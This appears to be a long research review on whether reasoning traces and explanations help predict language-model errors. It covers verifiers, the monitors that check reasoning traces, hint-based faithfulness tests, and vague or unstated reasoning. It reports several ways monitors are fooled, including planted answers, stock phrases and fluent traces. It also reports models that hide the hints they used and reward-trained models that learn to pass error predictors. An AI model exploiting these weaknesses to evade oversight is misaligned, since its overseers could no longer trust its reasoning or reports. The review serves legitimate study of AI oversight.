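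Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how much data a step-level verifier needs. Their verifier reads the first step, then the first two, and so on, and its first rejection marks the false step. Suppose a researcher chooses from |H| candidate verifiers, one of which is always right, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new traces is at most ε if the number of training traces is at least

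(1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

When a checker is chosen from a million candidates, about 370 labelled traces are enough to be 99% certain that its error rate is below 5%. This guarantee holds only if the new traces come from the same source as the training traces.

A verifier that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 22% of sound 12-step traces.

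Researchers often score verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing gives 50%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use another measure, verifier gain:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

If a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points.

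Current verifiers make many mistakes, both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500. Given 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, a verifier with these error rates would catch about 133 of the wrong answers but also reject about 130 of the right ones. On a different test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

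### The same verifier with and without the trace

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared verifiers' judgments of answers with and without the solver's reasoning trace, but did not record the solvers' confidence. Four solvers answered questions, and up to ten verifiers judged each answer under both conditions. The verifiers replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of their own.

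The table shows results for two of the solvers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of them correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4%. (Tu and colleagues report each kind of mistake as a share of all answers. The table converts these figures to shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.)

| Solver | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted, without trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers accepted, without trace | Right answers accepted, with trace |
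|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% | 91% | 74% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% | 87% | 94% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 94% | 78% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 63% | 92% | 78% |

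Claude's results are the strongest evidence for reading the trace. Claude caught 71% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers without the trace and 92% with it, and the share of accepted answers that were right rose from 49% to 69%. But it also rejected many more right answers with the trace, and its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%. More than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so the extra wrong answers it caught outnumbered the extra right answers it rejected.

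Claude only accepted or rejected each answer, so it is unclear whether the trace gave it better evidence or just made it stricter. If Claude had given a probability for each answer, researchers could have compared its performance with and without the trace at the same number of rejections. Of the three strong verifiers, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved its balanced accuracy on Qwen3-8B's answers, from 73% to 76%.

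DeepSeek-V3.1's traces had the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without the traces and 87% with them. Without traces, it had accepted 30% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, so DeepSeek-V3.1's were not especially hard to spot, and something in the traces made them convincing. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong.

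On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B, a weak verifier, caught fewer of its own wrong answers when it saw the reasoning trace. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the trace and 12 without it. Its verdicts were correct more often overall with the trace (94.6%, compared with 75.2% without it), but 94.0% of the answers were right, so a verifier that accepted everything would have done almost as well.

Tu and colleagues also built a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH-500, so a verifier that accepts every answer is 50% accurate. Reading the trace lowered the accuracy of five of the six verifiers, for example from 80.0% to 56.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 95.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o. Only Llama-3.1-8B improved, from 52.9% to 63.6%, mostly because it rejected fewer right answers.

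Even a clear improvement would be hard to interpret without a confidence baseline. A solver with high confidence may write a smoother trace, and if the verifier favors smooth traces, its verdict would partly reflect the solver's confidence. To measure what the trace adds beyond confidence, the standard design would need to give both error predictors the solver's confidence and the verifier's verdict made without the trace, and give only one of them the verdict made with the trace as well.

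A small net change can also hide larger effects in both directions. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), models answered questions alone and then with part of another model's trace. When the trace was cut off a tenth of the way through, one model's accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, because the trace corrected 6.2% of its answers and turned 3.7% from right to wrong. These models were answering questions, not checking answers, but changes in a checker's verdicts can be counted the same way. On Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, the trace led Claude to reject a wrong answer it had accepted in 16.6% of all cases, and to accept a wrong answer it had rejected in 0.6%. When Qwen3-8B was the checker, the trace led it to accept a wrong answer it had rejected in 34.0% of all cases.

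### Why a trace exposes or hides an error

A trace can expose an error by showing which alternatives the solver considered and dismissed. Tu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B when Toyota first came to the United States. It answered 1958, but the reference answer was 1957. In its trace, it noted that some sources give 1957 for the first imports, then settled on 1958 as the commonly accepted date. A verifier that sees only "1958" has to recall the 1957 date on its own.

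A reasoning trace can also be convincing even when it rests on an early mistake. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, Qwen3-8B linked the song to the wrong album, then described the woman it named as a fan with a connection to the band. Each later sentence fits the one before, so a verifier that checks only whether the trace is consistent will miss the mistake.

Tu and colleagues tested how much coherence matters and found that the checkers' verdicts depended heavily on how the trace read. Inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the boiling point of water, at the start of Qwen3-8B's traces lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers were right. Inserting the same statements at the end lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39.2%.

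Some verifiers accept text that contains no reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average share of wrong responses accepted to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

A verifier can write out its reasoning without really checking the steps it is judging. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in traces and examined what OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about them. When o4-mini missed an altered step, it usually just affirmed that the step was valid, whereas for those it caught, it tended to write that the step did not follow or contradicted an earlier one. It did better on steps with concrete mathematics, such as fractions and square roots, than on steps with procedural words such as "let" and "substitute".

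The errors a verifier catches also depend on its instructions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared a general question about errors with prompts that named particular kinds, such as a missing premise, and found that detection depends partly on whether the prompt's writer already suspects that kind of error. This limits the usefulness of verifiers, which may be most needed for errors nobody anticipated.

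### Do verifiers check the argument or the answer?

Many tests of verifiers supply the correct answer, which makes it hard to tell whether the verifier has checked the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) separated checking the answer from checking the reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all 237. The lead author resolved disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

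Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no false step, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. A checker that judged every step correctly would catch all 83 wrong answers but also flag 24 of the 154 right ones, so finding false steps is a good but imperfect way to predict wrong answers.

Eight models, which Yeadon and colleagues call monitors, read each solution and reported whether it contained a false step and where the first one was. They worked under four conditions:

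- **No reference answer.** The monitor saw only the question and the solution.
- **Unverified answer.** It also saw the correct answer, with a warning not to trust it.
- **Certified answer.** It was told that the answer was correct, but that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.
- **Revision.** It saw its first verdict again along with the certified answer, and could change its mind.

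Monitors' average balanced accuracy was 0.637 with no reference answer, 0.712 with an unverified one and 0.796 with a certified one. Locating the first false step remained much harder. Monitors named it in 26.1% of flawed solutions without a reference answer and 37.9% with a certified one.

The certified answer helped only when the solution's own answer was wrong, where it raised the share of solutions flagged by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, the share fell by 8.3 points, though with so few cases the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. A program that only compared final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888, well above the monitors' average.

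Yeadon and colleagues then took 82 solutions with wrong answers and, without changing the solutions, told seven of the monitors that those answers were known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no reference answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first false step exactly without a reference answer. Monitors passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, and in two when given the true one.

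The reverse lie had a similar effect. When the researchers told the monitor that another model's wrong answer was correct for 50 sound solutions, the share it flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion. A monitor that names a particular false step may therefore have inferred that there must be one, without finding a mistake.

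More capable monitors also missed more errors when told that wrong answers were correct. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong solutions without a reference answer, but 19.2% when told that the solutions' answers were correct. Trusting an answer described as certain isn't irrational, but such an answer can also be wrong by accident. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged the reference answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective.

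These results show that a verifier with a trusted answer relies heavily on whether the solution matches it. A verifier without one might solve the problem itself and compare answers. Its verdict could still predict errors well, but it would reflect agreement between two models rather than anything in the trace. Yeadon and colleagues didn't test this. All their conditions included the full solution and none included the solver's confidence, so the study can't show how much the trace helps predict errors beyond either the answer or the confidence score.

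Models that use a trace to answer a question also rely on its conclusion. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), accuracy with only the final line of a trace was within 2.0 percentage points of accuracy with the whole trace. Removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

*HSRM* (2026) found a similar pattern in a verifier trained on Qwen3's hidden states. States from the answer alone predicted correctness better than states from the reasoning and answer together. The model had already processed the reasoning by the time it wrote the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the reasoning is unnecessary.

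### Strong solvers, weak verifiers

The value of a reasoning trace probably depends on how strong the verifier is relative to the solver. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and logic, then judge one another's solutions. When the solver was stronger, verifiers rejected a smaller share of its wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of its right ones. An explanation is most valuable when it exposes errors, so this result is a reason for caution about checking a strong model with a weaker one.

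A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where verification improved steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On easy problems, this ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level. In some cases, GPT-4o was no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All these verifiers saw the full solutions, so the study doesn't separate the effect of seeing a solver's reasoning from the effect of seeing its answer.

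Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when it checked those of another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or models in their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

One possible reason is that reasoning models have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A confidence score stated after such a check may already reflect what the model would learn by verifying its answer again. A verifier from another model family is more likely to add information, just as a second model helped Tan and colleagues detect repeated errors. This explanation is a guess,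 because Lu and colleagues did not include the solver's confidence.

According to Yeadon and colleagues, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found that how much summaries and traces helped predict correctness depended substantially on the reader's strength and on whether the reader could see the original prompt. A reader who can't see the question may use the trace mainly to infer what the question was and how hard it looks.

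A strong solver's trace may also be hard for a weaker model to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues that strong models need to write traces that weaker models can use, especially if developers rely on cheap monitors. Providers can make checking harder by showing only a summary of the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that a summary may remove hedges and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

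### Catching an error and fixing it

A verifier that catches more errors doesn't necessarily lead to more right answers. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) studied systems that flag a suspicious reasoning trace and have the model try again. The model was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that solved 27.8% of 1,319 GSM8K problems on its first attempt.

Hegde's detector predicts wrong answers from the words of the reasoning trace and from signs of error in it, such as false equations, unused numbers and quantities with no apparent source. Its AUROC was 0.741. The study had no confidence baseline, so this result doesn't show what the trace adds to a confidence score.

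The detector struggled mainly because 67.1% of wrong traces contained no false equation. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied the remaining 41 by 2 to get $82. The arithmetic is right, but there was no reason to multiply 16 by 3, and the answer should be $18.

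To catch such errors, Hegde turns the trace into a small program, changes one number in the problem, and compares the program's answer with the model's answer to the changed problem. At a price of $5 per egg, the program gives $205, but the model answered $450. The mismatch suggests that the model does not reliably apply the method described in the trace. Of the 847 traces that could be tested, 31.6% had right answers, compared with 60.6% of those that passed. Combining this test with the detector raised the AUROC on these traces from 0.740 to 0.773, though Hegde had tried different weights on the same test data. The test also needs an extra query to the model, and Hegde did not compare it with the obvious alternative of asking the original question again and checking whether the answers agree.

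Whether retrying helps depends on three rates. Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the share of those that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged right answers that a retry spoils. If N answers are flagged, the number of right answers changes by

N[πR − (1 − π)D]

Retrying flagged answers produces a net gain only if π, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is greater than D/(R + D), where R is the share of wrong answers that retries repair and D is the share of right answers that they spoil. Hegde's detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong ones (12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones (74.6%), for a net gain of eight. At those rates the break-even value of π was 85.9%, which the detector only just exceeded. None of Hegde's retry methods improved accuracy significantly. With the same repair rate and the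 same number of retries, even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 answers.

Those rates come from one weak model and may be very different for current ones. The formula also applies to other responses to a warning. If a human expert repaired 90% of wrong answers and spoiled 2% of right ones, the break-even value would be about 2%. A detector too inaccurate to justify a retry could then still help choose which answers to send to the expert, and the cost of the expert's time would matter more than the risk of spoiling right answers.

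Retrying until a verifier accepts also raises the chance that a wrong answer gets through. If a solver always gets a certain question wrong and the verifier accepts 20% of its wrong traces, the verifier has an 89% chance of accepting at least one of ten independent attempts. Balcan and colleagues note that their basic guarantee fails under retrying, both because the solver gets many chances and because its revised traces may differ from those the verifier learned from. They therefore also study a stricter kind of verifier, which accepts no faulty trace on most problems but may reject some sound ones.

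## Must an explanation be faithful to predict errors?

An unfaithful explanation can still predict errors if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. A faithful explanation may not predict them, because it identifies what drove a prediction, and the same things can drive right and wrong predictions. The table gives an example of each combination of faithfulness and error prediction.

| | Helps predict errors | Doesn't help predict errors |
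|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Attributions correctly show that some flu predictions rest on the patient's ID number, and those predictions are wrong more often. | Attributions correctly show that every flu prediction rests on sneezing and a headache, whether or not the patient has flu. |
| Unfaithful | A model picks an answer, then invents a justification that misquotes the passage mostly when the answer is wrong. | A model copies its answer from a hint and writes equally tidy working whether the hint is right or wrong. |

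Let R be whatever actually drove the prediction. An explanation that revealed all of R and nothing else would add I(T; R | S) bits to the confidence score. This is zero if, at every level of confidence, right and wrong predictions have the same mix of causes. Any explanation Z produced from R and the score alone is subject to the same limit:

I(T; Z | S) ≤ I(T; R | S)

An explanation can exceed this limit only by using something that didn't affect the prediction. For example, a model might guess an answer and then search the passage for support. If the guess is wrong, the passage may not support it, and the resulting weak justification is a sign of the error.

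Some explanations are evidence about the answer itself. If a model guesses that 8,051 is not prime and only afterwards finds that it equals 83 × 97, the factorization is an unfaithful explanation of the guess but still proves the answer right.

### Rationales from early language models

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) tested whether mistakes in a model's explanation indicate a wrong answer. Each prompt contained 6 to 32 solved examples with explanations, and the model explained its own answer in the same style, either before or after giving it. Ye and Durrett used four models, mainly InstructGPT, all of which are now long out of date.

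Ye and Durrett scored each explanation on two properties. It was factual if it agreed with the passage, and consistent if a human reader would say the answer follows from it. When asked how many chapters a manga series has, InstructGPT took the number 64 from a misleading paragraph about something else, so its explanation was not factual. When asked which of two men was older, it gave both birth dates correctly but then named the younger man, so its explanation was not consistent. Ye and Durrett used simple rules to score the explanations for a set of artificial questions, and scored the others by hand.

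The table shows how often each property matched correctness. A match means that the explanation had the property and the answer was right, or that the explanation lacked the property and the answer was wrong. Each row covers 250 questions. Predicting that every answer is right would give a match rate equal to the figure in the accuracy column.

| Questions | Explanation written | Accuracy | Factuality matches | Consistency matches |
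|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Before the answer | 58.4% | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Artificial | After the answer | 54.8% | 89.6% | 57.2% |
| HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs | Before the answer | 62.0% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs | After the answer | 54.0% | 77.6% | 67.2% |
| Sentence pairs (E-SNLI) | After the answer | 62.0% | Not scored | 62.0% |

For HotpotQA with the explanation first, the published percentages imply that 152 of the 199 answers with factual explanations were right (76%), compared with three of the other 51 (6%). Inconsistent explanations were also a strong sign of a wrong answer, but only 22 of the 250 explanations were inconsistent. Three of those 22 came with right answers.

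On the artificial questions, factuality matched correctness more often when the explanation came after the answer, and this was true of all four models. An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, so an explanation doesn't need to cause an answer to reveal that it is wrong. (It may still describe the model's real reasons, so these explanations were not necessarily unfaithful.)

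To automate the check, Ye and Durrett approximated factuality by word overlap. They scored each sentence of the explanation by the largest share of its words found in any one paragraph, then used the lowest sentence score for the whole explanation. For example, if one sentence has all its words in a single paragraph and the closest match for the other has six of its eight words, the explanation scores 0.75.

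They then compared the answer's probability alone with a small error predictor that combined this probability with the overlap score. On HotpotQA, the predictor, trained on 64 labelled answers, raised average accuracy over all levels of coverage from 64.4% to 68.8%. Replacing the overlap score with features from another language model gave 66.1%. Refitting the probability alone would not normally change how it ranks answers, so the 4.4-point gain is evidence that the overlap score adds information beyond confidence. The estimate of the gain is imprecise, though, because results varied by about three points between training sets.

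For the sentence pairs, using the overlap score to adjust the probabilities of the three possible labels gave an accuracy of 68.5% with 128 labelled examples. Adjusting the probabilities without the score gave 65.4%. With 32 examples, the overlap score made no difference. These figures measure how well the adjusted model does the task, not how well the explanation predicts the original model's errors.

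### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers usually test attributions by removing features. One common measure, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features with their average values and checks whether the output changes most when the group's attributions are large.

Researchers can test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question and keep the cases in which the model switches to B. If the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, they count it as unfaithful.

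They can also edit the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) lists three ways to do this: cutting it short, adding mistakes to its steps, and paraphrasing it. If the model gives the same answer after someone cuts or corrupts its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the exact wording.

These tests can give conflicting results for the same trace. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the usual result of hint tests. At least 80% of traces failed for every model, dataset and type of hint. They then applied other tests to the failed traces, including one that makes the model unlearn single steps of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that this test could assess contained a step that affected the answer.

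Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a model. When they sampled Gemma-3-4B 16 times, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor was close to 90%. More samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker. This argument is of limited use to someone checking an answer, because they usually have only one trace, which may omit an influence that another sample would have mentioned.

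*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also points out that it is unclear how mentioning a hint relates to having a trace that influences the answer. A study that links "faithfulness" to errors could therefore reach a different conclusion with a different test of faithfulness.

### When the trace leaves out a hint

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) planted misleading hints in 498 multiple-choice questions for 12 open reasoning models. In 10,506 cases, the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Young searched the reasoning trace and the visible answer for keywords related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

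| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader who sees only the answer would therefore miss most references to the hint. The share with keywords only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Keyword matching is crude, since words like "pattern" and "source" can appear for other reasons.

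Every answer in this analysis was wrong, so it can't show whether mentioning a hint predicts errors. That requires both right and wrong hints. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 100 competition maths problems. GPT-4o's accuracy was 17.5% without a hint and 47.9% when the prompt attributed the right answer to a professor, but only 4.2% of the traces acknowledged that hint. When the professor's answer was wrong, 2.2% acknowledged it. Almost all traces left out the hint whether it was right or wrong, so its omission didn't help predict errors.

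Gemini 2 Flash behaved differently, acknowledging none of the right hints from the professor and 25.7% of the wrong ones, possibly because the wrong hints conflicted with its own working. Its accuracy was 94.4% with right hints and 62.9% with wrong ones. Because its traces acknowledged the hint more often in the condition with more errors, an error predictor could have used acknowledgment as a warning sign. Only 35 of the 100 responses to wrong hints followed the required format, so the figures are rough. Neither hint study had a confidence baseline.

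### When the trace doesn't affect the answer

Training can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less important to them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models by rewarding only right final answers. They cut each trace after every token and forced the model to answer. If the full trace has N tokens, and p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, then

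causal importance = (1/N) Σ D(p_k, p_N)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, the trace has no causal importance. If the probability is 0.1 until the last token and then jumps to 0.9, the causal importance is about 0.53 bits.

For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell during training on 19 of 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also removed the answer from each trace and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer it from what remained, with and without the original question. On 17 tasks, the two results agreed less often after training. On one matrix-rearrangement task, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans.

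Vague traces are probably a bigger problem for predicting errors than traces that don't affect the answer, because a vague trace contains little to check. A trace with no effect on the answer can still contain a false statement that occurs mainly with wrong answers. The study didn't test whether the traces predicted errors, and it had no confidence baseline.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a small set of good traces before rewarding right answers. The other was to reward causal importance and clarity as well as right answers, which improved both qualities without reducing accuracy.

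### Judging an explanation by the predictor it induces

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose to judge an explanation by how well it can rebuild the model's predictions. For tabular data, they turn an explanation into one curve per feature, which gives that feature's effect at each value, and add up the effects:

g(x) = c₀ + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

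They then measure how much of a target's variation g reproduces on new cases. Their main target is the model's own output. On 13 real datasets, SHAP reproduced 80% of the variation in output and LIME 54%, while two methods based on average effects reproduced 70% and 71%.

They also scored the same predictors against the true outcome. On the classification tasks, the predictor built from SHAP had an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the original models and 0.900 for a simple additive model that used no explanation.

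Neither score measures how well an explanation predicts the model's errors. If g reproduced the model's output perfectly, it would repeat every mistake, and comparing g with the model would reveal none of them. The method could target errors by replacing the outcome with correctness T and including confidence in the baseline. It would then have to fit weights to the effects, because adding up SHAP values gives back the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer avoid fitting because a flexible predictor can learn patterns that the explanation doesn't contain. The standard design handles this problem by giving both error predictors the same inputs apart from the explanation.

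*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes a similar choice for language models' explanations of their own answers. It tests whether an explanation helps another model predict what the first model will do, not whether the first model is right.

### Do more faithful explanations contain more extra information?

No published study seems to have measured both the faithfulness of a set of explanations and the extra information they contain, though some come close.

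In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge whether reasoning traces from four models were faithful. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine.

| Experts' judgement | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 605 | 189 | 76% |
| Unfaithful | 185 | 204 | 48% |

These counts give a correlation of 0.29 between faithfulness and correctness. The faithfulness judgement provides 0.057 bits of information about correctness and has an AUROC of 0.64. These figures do not hold confidence fixed, so some or all of that information may already be in a confidence score. The counts also pool four models and four sets of questions, and hard questions may produce both more errors and more unfaithful traces. The relationship can reverse when comparing models. On the algebra questions, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate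 than Llama 3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful traces (26% against 22%).

The experts could see only the text, so they looked for signs such as skipped steps and sudden reversals. These are also signs of poor reasoning, so the label would be linked to errors even if it carried little information about what happened inside the model. In one case, a model traced the word "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep, then correctly answered that "coma" did not originally stand for anything. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful because the conclusion seemed to overturn the earlier steps without explanation.

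*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) did include a confidence baseline for images. In the study, 320 people judged whether a classifier's labels were right. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images, including some altered to fool it. Everyone saw the image, the label and the confidence score, and most also saw one type of explanation. The explanations included GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, which are attribution methods that highlight the pixels behind the classifier's label, and a salient-object map, which highlights the most noticeable object. The salient-object map doesn't use the classifier at all, so it can't be a faithful explanation of the classifier's predictions.

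| What people saw besides the image and label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM had passed an earlier test of whether its heatmaps depend on what the network has learned, yet it helped people no more than the salient-object map, which doesn't use the classifier at all. Heatmaps helped more when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. All three types, including the salient-object map, then raised accuracy by about two to four percentage points over confidence alone. Part of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention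 to the object, which a heatmap can do without being faithful to the classifier. These results are for people, and a trained error predictor might get more from GradCAM.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that three automatic scores for heatmaps correlated poorly with people's accuracy. However, those scores measure whether a heatmap covers the object, not whether it is faithful.

Selbæk and Hammer found that, across all their datasets and models, a faithfulness test called faithfulness correlation had a rank correlation of 0.63 with how well an explanation reproduced the model's output. When they ranked the four explanation methods on the same model and data, the average rank correlation was 0.45. Because the target was the model's output, these results don't show whether faithfulness helps predict errors.

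A direct study could apply a removal or truncation test to each explanation, then compare how much the explanations that pass and those that fail improve error prediction beyond confidence scores. The two groups should contain questions of similar difficulty, since a model may rely more on its reasoning when a question is hard.

### Are unfaithful signals fragile?

The main argument for requiring faithfulness is that other signals may disappear while the errors remain. Training or a new prompt can change the style of a reasoning trace without affecting the answer if the answer doesn't depend on the trace. If it does, a mistake in the reasoning usually has to appear in the trace, and removing the mistake will tend to change the answer.

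On Ye and Durrett's artificial questions, when the model gave its explanation after its answer, 93% of the answers with factual explanations were right, compared with 14% of the others. Suppose further training taught the model to quote only real sentences from the passage but didn't improve its answers. Every explanation would then be factual, about 55% of the answers would still be right, and factuality would no longer help predict errors.

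Some recent findings make this a practical concern. In Yu and colleagues' study, traces became less informative on many tasks although nobody trained the models to write vague ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems this way that the institute estimates would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for earlier models.

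An explanation can help predict errors without reflecting how the model reached its answer, as long as researchers keep checking that it works. After each change to the model or prompt, they can collect new predictions with known answers and re-estimate how much the explanations add to confidence scores. Confidence scores need the same checks, and so do faithful explanations, since even an error predictor built on attributions can fail on a new dataset.

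Revalidation requires known answers, which are scarce for the questions people most need help with. It also works poorly if a developer uses the error predictor as a reward in training, because the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the predictor accepts. A signal measured before such training could disappear by the next check.

Some unfaithful signals are more vulnerable to this than others. A model can learn to stop writing "maybe" without becoming more accurate, but training cannot make a false factorisation multiply out correctly. An explanation that includes a proof the reader can check remains useful however the model arrived at the answer. Faithfulness matters more when there is no such proof and the reader has to judge from the model's stated reasons whether to trust the answer.
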